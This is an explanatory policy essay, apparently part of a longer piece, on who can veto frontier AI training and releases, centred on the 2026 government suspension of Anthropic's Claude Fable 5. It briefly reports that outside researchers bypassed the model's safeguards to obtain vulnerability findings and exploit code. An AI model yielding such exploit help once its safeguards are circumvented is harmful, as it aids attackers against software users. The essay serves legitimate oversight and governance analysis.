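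The White House has asked companies to rely on boards and auditors. On September 29, 2026, six of them signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

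The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the White House published dates that it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- **By December 31, 2026,** each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
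- **By January 31, 2027,** each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies have committed to hiring auditors but have not set a date for the auditors to finish their work. The published commitments also don't make a training run or a release depend on an auditor's approval, so an auditor who found a serious problem would have no power to stop either one.

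An AI auditor whom the chief executive can replace would be in a much weaker position than a public company's financial auditor. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of independent directors hires and pays the financial auditor, so managers can't easily drop one who criticizes them.

An outside evaluator can learn a lot about a company without having any power to block it. METR, for example, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

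METR had seen the evidence, as a key holder needs to, but the redactions made it harder for anyone else to check METR's judgment. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since research methods can be valuable and easy to copy, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could check the redactions without making the redacted material public. METR did show some independence by saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

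### What stopped Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of a government stopping an AI model is the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both.

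The order applied only to foreigners, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, said the company would switch off both models for all users to ensure compliance. The company later explained that it had cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

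Anthropic and the Commerce Department gave different reasons for the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

The Commerce Department's letter, seen by Reuters, gave a broader reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could use the models. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about such users but didn't explain which of their activities the models would help.

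These accounts are compatible. The Amazon report probably explains why the government acted that week, while the fear of foreign military use gave it a legal basis for export controls. How serious the flaw was and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it remain in dispute.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. David Sacks said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and later reported that every model it tried, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

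If Anthropic's tests were sound, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers, because they could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. The government would have needed to run the same comparison as Anthropic to know whether the order was worthwhile.

On June 26 the department let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also stopped more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right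 to reimpose the controls, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### Was this an outside veto?

In one sense, the government held the final authority. Anthropic's chief executive couldn't overrule the government's order, and the company complied within hours even though it disagreed. The threat of criminal and civil penalties was enough to make it comply, without the government holding a technical key.

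But the order came after customers had already used the model for three days. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its deployment before its release. If so, one part of the government approved the model before another part, or the same part with new information, stopped it.

The order also put few limits on internal use. Anthropic's US employees could still lawfully use the models and train new ones, so the order would have done little to stop a chief executive from misusing a model inside the company. It did bar foreign employees, whom Rozenshtein thought the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government.

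The government also did not apply a published standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the order's breadth as unprecedented and notes that some suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Without a published standard, it is hard to rule out that the order was retaliation, though these events don't show that it was.

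A government that can block a model can also demand other things in return for allowing it. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The conditions made public all concern security, but a government could use the same power to demand that a model favor its policies or that the company drop its limits on military use.

The government also influenced a company it had not ordered to stop. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some users. Even a voluntary arrangement may be hard for a company to decline just after a competitor has lost its best product for two weeks.

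*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, makes a similar point about companies that negotiate with the government one at a time. It contrasts the US approach with the European Union's AI Act. A June 2 executive order gives the US government an early look at models that meet a classified threshold, while published law sets out the EU's powers to demand information and evaluate models. In September, a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the White House to release its review framework.

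Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. But a government can keep the tests secret and still publish who decides, what kinds of evidence count and how a company can appeal. In June, Anthropic called for a legal process with clear, fair and technically grounded rules, and Amodei's later plan would create one.

### Other companies and courts

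The Fable case also shows what it might be like for another company to hold a key. Amazon invests in, supplies and competes with Anthropic, and its researchers reportedly prompted the order. No public evidence suggests that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor, and it worked with Anthropic on the fix. But a company in that position would have good reason both to protect its investment and to delay a competitor's model.

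A cloud company can physically stop work on its own chips, which no auditor can do. To use that power well, it would have to know what the work was for, and AI companies use encryption and other protections partly to keep cloud staff from finding out. The cloud company could instead require an auditor's signed approval for each large run, without inspecting the run itself. But the auditor would then be making the decision, and an AI company with several cloud suppliers could move the run to one that didn't require approval.

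Courts are harder for a chief executive or an agency to influence, but they are slow and can act only when someone brings a case. A legal technology company sued over the Fable order on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later. The legal questions were serious because, although export rules clearly cover a transfer of model weights, it's doubtful that letting someone send questions to a model over the internet counts as an export.

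In the United States, officials generally need approval from a special court before they wiretap someone for foreign intelligence. In an emergency, they can start first and apply within seven days. A similar court, advised by technical experts, could rule on an AI company's most dangerous training runs before they begin. The emergency exception would be risky for AI, though, because a week may be long enough to copy a model or use it for a serious attack.

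### When the customer fears the lock

A key held by an outside party can also endanger whoever depends on the model. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Officers once feared that locks on nuclear weapons would leave them unable to fire, but those locks belonged to their own government, whereas Anthropic is a private company that wanted to limit how the military used its product.

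Courts have disagreed about the supply-chain designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August 2026 that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security argument and upheld its designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

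The Pentagon's concern is reasonable within limits. A supplier that controls the servers could cut off a model during a war, and one that sends updates could change how the model behaves. The military could avoid both by running a fixed copy on its own machines. But the model might still refuse some orders because of its training, and retraining it to obey would also remove a safeguard against unlawful orders.

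In February the government objected to a company having a veto over military use, and in June it exercised a veto over the same company's product. Each side had reason to distrust the other with sole control. Congress could settle part of the dispute over military use by defining in law what the armed forces may do with AI, and neither a defense secretary nor a chief executive could change that law alone.

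### Dividing the outside key

No single holder in the table has enough power, knowledge and independence to be an obvious choice. A company could instead divide the authority by requiring two of three outside holders to consent to its most dangerous decisions. Suppose that each holder approves 10 percent of dangerous runs and refuses 10 percent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

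| Consent required from | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three holders | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three holders | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring all three holders to approve gives the best protection against a dangerous run, but it would also stop more than a quarter of the safe ones, which would give the company a strong reason to look for a way around the system. Requiring two of three protects better against a dangerous run than a single holder does and stops fewer safe ones. It also prevents any one holder from approving a run alone or blocking it out of spite.

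These figures depend on the holders being independent of one another. If the holders are a government agency, an auditor that needs the agency's license and a cloud company with large government contracts, the government may be able to influence all three, and their signatures would then depend largely on one decision. A better group might include a committee of the AI company's board whose members the chief executive can't remove, and an auditor whom neither the AI company nor the government can dismiss before a fixed term ends.
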